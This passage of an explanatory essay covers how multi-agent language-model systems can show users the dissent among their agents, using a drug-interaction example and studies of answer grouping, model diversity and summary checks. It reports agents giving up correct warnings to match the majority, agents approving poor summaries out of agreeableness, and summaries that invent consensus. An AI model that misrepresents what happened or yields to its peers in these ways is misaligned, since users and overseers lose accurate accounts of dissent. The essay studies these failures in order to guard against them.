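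| Agent 1: safe | Agent 2: not safe |
| --- | --- |
| Drug references list no interaction between these two. Many people take both. | The first drug slows the liver's removal of the second, which can then build up in the blood. |

Showing every answer in full quickly adds to reading time. Five answers of 200 words each would take about four minutes to read. Showing one answer from each side is shorter, but someone has to choose which agent represents each side. Two equal columns also make the sides look evenly matched, whether the vote was 3 to 2 or 15 to 1.

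The full record includes the first-round answers, every later change and the reasons the agents gave:

| Agent | First answer | Final answer | Reason given for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Safe | Safe | No change |
| 2 | Not safe | Safe | "The other agents agree that it is safe" |
| 3 | Safe at a low dose | Safe | None |
| 4 | Not safe | Safe | None |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | No change |

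Only this form shows that the advice about the dose disappeared along with the warnings. Few patients would read it, especially with sixteen agents and several rounds. It can also mislead a careful reader, because an agent's stated reason for switching may not be why it switched.

None of the five forms helps when every agent makes the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which three specialist agents interpreted an image of a diseased liver and spleen. All three chose the same wrong answer and justified it in the same way, so there was no dissent to display.

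### Saving and grouping the answers

Every way of showing the spread depends on the agents' first-round answers, which the system has to save before the discussion. For each agent, the system should store the answer, the reasons, any conditions or doubts, and the name of the model.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways grouping can go wrong. A model can exaggerate the disagreement by separating equivalent answers, or hide some of it by merging different ones. The paper cites audits in which models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy, and most of the errors involved long-winded refusals to answer. If each answer had an independent 6% chance of landing in the wrong group, about a quarter of five-answer sets would contain an error. Medical advice with conditions attached is probably harder to group than short facts.

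A common way to test whether two answers mean the same thing is to check whether each implies the other. "Safe" implies "safe at a low dose", but "safe at a low dose" does not imply "safe", so the two belong in separate groups. Another method, which needs less computation, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers whose numbers are close. But *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that similar answers are not necessarily equivalent. "These drugs are safe together" and "these drugs are not safe together" differ by one word, and a crude similarity measure might group them together.

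*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses a rule that prevents this kind of error. Its system records which policies Swiss members of parliament supported or opposed, and it has to merge different names for the same policy, such as "pension age increase" and "statutory retirement age reform". When deciding whether to merge two entries, it compares their names only if the entries record the same position (for, against or abstaining) and affect the same groups of people. A drug app could likewise keep answers with different verdicts or conditions separate, however similar their wording.

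The right grouping depends on what the answers are for. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, uses a prompt that groups answers if they recommend the same drug or class of drugs. That may be fine for comparing treatment plans, but not if only one drug in the class interacts with something the patient already takes. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris" counts the same as "Paris". A developer who uses such a prompt should save the hedge separately, or the count won't show an agent's doubt.

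Developers can avoid much of this work by asking for structured answers. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats multiple-choice answers as equal if they select the same option, and maths answers as equal if they are mathematically equal, so a program can group them. In the drug case, each agent could choose "safe", "safe with conditions", "not safe" or "not enough information", then state any conditions in a separate field.

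### Copies of one model and different models

Suppose that agents 1, 3 and 5, which answered "safe", are three runs of one model, while agents 2 and 4, which answered "not safe", run on two others. "Safe" leads 3 to 2 if we count agents, but "not safe" leads 2 to 1 if we count models. Neither count is clearly right, because the three runs may repeat one mistake, but their model may also be the most accurate of the three. If the runs' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the three runs count as about 1.2 independent agents under the formula that Hossain and colleagues used. The simplest honest display gives both counts, as in "3 of 5 agents, all running on the same model".

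The choice of models matters even more when a question has no correct answer. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, ran 120 simulated deliberations on two policy questions: how child welfare services should balance keeping families together with keeping children safe, and how cities should make housing affordable. In each deliberation, three agents each argued for one option, criticized the others and defended their own. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings. Sela told each evaluator to judge by particular values, such as security, practicality or simplicity.

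For each question, Sela ran 25 deliberations in which every agent used the same small model, Mistral-7B, and 35 in which each evaluator used a different small model. Sela measured agreement by first-choice concentration. If *v* of the seven evaluators prefer the most popular option, the published values follow

(*v* − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3).

This is 100% when all seven agree and 14.3% for a 3–2–2 split, the most even one possible.

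| Question | One model | Seven models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child welfare | 70.9% (5.6 of 7 evaluators) | 46.1% (4.5 of 7) |
| Housing | 46.0% (4.5 of 7) | 22.9% (3.4 of 7) |

The mix of models also changed which housing option won most often. Public housing won 23 of the 25 deliberations with Mistral alone. With seven models, rent control won 15 of 35 and public housing 12. Someone who used only Mistral would have seen a stable verdict that depended heavily on the choice of model.

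Some of the additional disagreement came from the evaluators' models rather than their assigned values. Three of the seven evaluators had the same instruction to prioritize security but ran on different models, and they often behaved differently. The debaters' models changed along with the evaluators', so the debates may have differed too. Mistral was the only model that Sela tested alone, and another model might have produced more varied evaluations.

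Sela then tried giving more weight to evaluators that reasoned more faithfully from their values. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each evaluator's reasoning without access to its ranking. Weighting by these scores lowered concentration on child welfare from 46.1% to 40.8%. It raised concentration on housing from 22.9% to 26.6%, because the two highest-scoring perspectives tended to favour deregulation. In 19 of the 35 mixed housing deliberations, the weighted and unweighted points produced different winners. Sela recommends reporting both results, since a gap between them shows that the models represent some perspectives less faithfully than others.

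### Letting dissenting agents check the summary

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the summaries it examined represented people with minority opinions less well. One safeguard is to show each dissenting agent the summary of its view before showing it to the user.

A developer could adapt a procedure from Gudiño-Rosero's system. Agents that represent members of one party each state a position, and a mediator drafts a joint statement. Each agent compares the draft with its own position and reports what the draft reflects correctly, omits or distorts. The mediator then revises the statement using these comments. Each agent also gives a one-sentence verdict, which a program converts to a rating from 1 to 5 by comparing it with five reference sentences. Asking for the number directly works less well because models tend to give ratings near the middle.

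If a draft reads "two agents advised some caution", agents 2 and 4 should report that their answer was "not safe" and that the draft leaves out the reason. The request to check the draft should include the agent's own first answer but not the majority's arguments. In Sela's early trials, one opposing critique could make a small model abandon its position. Models that re-read only their own reasoning never changed their votes in ten test runs. If an agent still objects after two or three revisions, the system can print the agent's own words instead.

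An agent's approval of a summary is less reliable than a person's, because a model that tends to agree may accept a poor one. Developers can measure how often this happens by deleting the main reason from some draft summaries and counting how many deletions the agents fail to report.

A summary can also contain agreement that never existed. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, built a check for this and tested it on simulated crisis committees with a fixed budget. One model writes a summary, and a stronger one checks whether the debate log supports each sentence. At least 95% of the sentences must have support, so a summary shorter than twenty sentences fails if any sentence lacks it. If the summary fails, the first model tries again. After three failures, the system publishes a "Divergence Report" that lists the unresolved claims and the conflicting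 sources.

Revision raised the average share of supported sentences from 28.8% to 61.7% in debates with severe conflict, and from 18.3% to 58.6% in milder ones. The system still issued Divergence Reports in 75% of the severe debates and 60% of the milder ones. Because the reports were nearly as common after mild conflict, they are only a weak sign that the agents strongly disagreed. The researchers also gave the writer no way to report a lack of consensus, which probably made unsupported summaries more likely.

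The check catches invented claims but not omissions. A summary that left out both drug warnings could still get a perfect score, as long as the log supported everything it included. The dissenting agents' review catches omissions, so a careful designer would use both.

### Prototypes that keep minority answers

Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026), in *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, sent invented patient cases to more than 30 language models and kept all the diagnoses for a clinician to consider. A diagnosis counts as primary if at least 30% of the models suggest it, as an alternative if 10% to 29% do, and as a minority diagnosis if fewer than 10% do. The clinician also sees which models suggested each diagnosis and what is known about those models.

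These thresholds suit a large panel better than a small one. With five agents, one vote is already 20%, so the minority category would always be empty. In the drug case, "not safe" got 40% of the votes and would be a primary answer alongside "safe".

Across twelve cases, agreement on the leading diagnosis ranged from 48% to 95%. For a case of IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease, the models produced 58 alternative diagnoses, some of them implausible. In the published table, the leading diagnosis differs from the condition in the case's name in six of the twelve cases, and agreement in those six was mostly high. For example, 90% of the models agreed on post-traumatic stress disorder in the case named after Wilson's disease, a disorder of copper metabolism. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, which could be an error in the table. If the names give the intended diagnoses, the models often agreed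 on a wrong one.

Information about the models can also mislead, for instance when a clinician trusts a model because of where it came from. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a regional model recognizing familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease, when other models miss it. But in the demonstration, European models mentioned the disease 2.0 times per model, compared with 5.6 for American models.

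MEDLEY has not been clinically validated. Abtahi and colleagues used no real patients and did not measure accuracy, safety or usefulness to clinicians, so the demonstration shows only that a system can collect and sort this many opinions.

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, built a system for broader decisions, such as software design and public policy. Four agents with different roles each submit a view privately. The system merges equivalent proposals, the agents challenge and revise them, and the session ends with a "decision packet". The packet contains the chosen option, unresolved objections, a minority report, next steps and conditions for reopening the decision, which in the drug case might include a change of dose.

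On 45 tasks, Prakash's system used about 62 times as many tokens as a single agent but scored lower, 8.24 to 8.84 out of 10, when a model graded the results. The gap was wider on routine tasks, where the system scored 5.39 and the single agent 7.88. The system scored higher only on hidden profile tasks (9.56 to 9.25). It produced a minority report 98% of the time, but Prakash checked only that the reports were present, not whether they were accurate or helped anyone decide.

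A developer can show a split among the agents with a plain vote and saved answers, without a long, structured discussion. This would take far less compute, because the discussion accounts for most of the difference.

### Showing disagreement selectively

Visible agreement made people follow wrong advice more often in the car-price experiment, so Mishra and colleagues propose three changes to such displays, but they did not test any of them.

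One proposal is to show the agents' individual answers only when they conflict. The patient would see the split after a 3-to-2 vote but only "safe" after a 5-to-0 vote, without the persuasive "5 of 5". Hiding unanimity this way may not work for long, because regular users could learn that an answer without a notice is unanimous. The rule also has to compare first-round answers, or the two agents that switched would never trigger a notice.

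Abtahi and colleagues suggest a similar approach for clinicians. The screen would show the leading diagnosis and a sign of how uncertain it is, and clinicians could click to see the other diagnoses. It would display the full range only when disagreement is high enough to matter. They haven't tested this with clinicians either, and leave open where to set the threshold.

Mishra and colleagues also propose telling users how often the majority has been right when agents disagreed, for example, "When our agents split 3 to 2 on drug questions, the majority has been right 70% of the time." To do this, a developer needs a record of past votes on questions with known answers. The idea has some indirect support from experiments that Mishra and colleagues cite, in which people got better at telling right advice from wrong when they learned how likely the AI was to be correct or how uncertain it was.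 Those experiments did not use splits between agents.

The last proposal is to explain the conflict instead of giving a separate case for each side. The patient might read, "The agents disagree about whether the first drug affects the liver enough to matter." The related evidence is mixed. In one experiment that Mishra and colleagues cite, inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. In another, by Reingold and colleagues, overreliance could increase when a simple notice of disagreement also gave details of what each model had relied on.

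Masłowski and Chudziak came closer to a direct test. They showed 33 people, mostly students and graduates in technical subjects, the raw debates and two reports on each, a Divergence Report and an ordinary summary. For a debate that ended in deadlock, participants gave the Divergence Report an average trust score of 3.27 out of 5 and the ordinary summary 2.45, although two thirds found the ordinary summaries more fluent. This suggests people can appreciate a frank report of disagreement. However, the participants could see the debate, which users normally don't, and the study measured their opinions of the reports, not whether they made better decisions.

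### Objections to showing dissent

Too much information can make decisions worse, and a clinician shown 58 alternative diagnoses might well miss the important one. Showing the details only on request mostly solves this problem. But many people will never open them, so a warning of serious harm needs to be on the first screen if the harm is likely enough to justify a check.

Disclosure can also create false balance by making a weak minority look as credible as the majority. In the 2-to-1 votes that He and colleagues audited, the minority was right about a quarter of the time, so two equal columns would have made it look more reliable than it was. The summarizing model's prompt can make this worse. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) includes two prompts for compiling agents' views. With one, the model has to produce a "balanced pro-con matrix", which could lead it to strengthen the weaker side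 of a 15-to-1 vote. With the other, it has to keep every distinct point, merge only near-duplicates, and not balance, rank or add anything. The second prompt is safer for reporting dissent, provided the display also shows how many agents hold each view and their track record.

A system that reports splits will also report unanimous votes, which can be more persuasive than they should be. It helps to state whether the agents agreed before the discussion and whether they ran on different models. If all five agents ran on the same model, "five runs of one model agreed" is more accurate than "five of five agents agreed" and sounds less impressive. It is unknown whether this wording makes people more careful.

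A system designed to report dissent may start to produce it because it is asked to, and given the evidence, I find this objection the hardest to dismiss.

Prakash's system wrote minority reports for 98% of 45 tasks, including at least four of the five routine tasks with clear answers. In *DiscoUQ* (2026), one of the five agents is a "Devil's Advocate", so a 4-to-1 split may partly reflect that agent's assigned role.

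Developers can avoid overstating disagreement by counting only agents that were free to choose any answer, which excludes agents told to object. Those agents can still find useful arguments, but the display should label these as assigned objections. The report of minority answers also needs to be optional, so that the system can state "no agent gave a different answer" when that is true.

Courts have long published dissenting opinions. When the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896, Justice John Marshall Harlan alone dissented. The judgment still took effect, but the Court rejected segregation in public schools in 1954, and Harlan's published dissent is now far more admired than the majority's opinion. Dissenting judges write their own opinions, so the majority can't weaken their arguments.

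The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment without dissents, a practice that its defenders say protects the judges' independence. Comparing courts with language-model agents has limits, because judges put their names and reputations behind a dissent, and most of their readers are lawyers with time to study it.

### Matching the form to the question

For quick factual questions, one answer is usually enough, with a vote count when the first-round vote is close. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia doesn't need to see the minority answers, but learning that only 3 of 5 agents agreed would give them a good reason to look it up.

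For high-stakes questions, the first screen should include a minority report with the reason for the warning and a way to check it. A patient could take that reason to a pharmacist. A pharmacist using the system directly would also benefit from seeing the complete answers side by side, since an expert can judge the arguments and may notice something the summary left out.

On questions of value, the positions and the reasons for them matter more than how many agents hold each one. If a user asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, a side-by-side view could present the case for cleaner air and the case for people who have to drive, without naming a winner. Pesare, Hose and colleagues (2026) propose a similar design in *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems*. Agents with different assigned positions debate without a coordinator and look for a compromise.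 If they find none, the user sees each agent's position and makes the decision. The paper reports no experiment. A product that used this design should tell users that the developer assigned the positions, so that they don't mistake the split for a survey of opinion.

The full record is most useful after something goes wrong. If the patient were harmed, an investigator would want to know that two agents had warned of the danger, when they changed their answers, and what they had read just before. Developers can keep this record even if the screen shows only one word, but because medical questions are sensitive, the logs would need strict limits on access and storage time.
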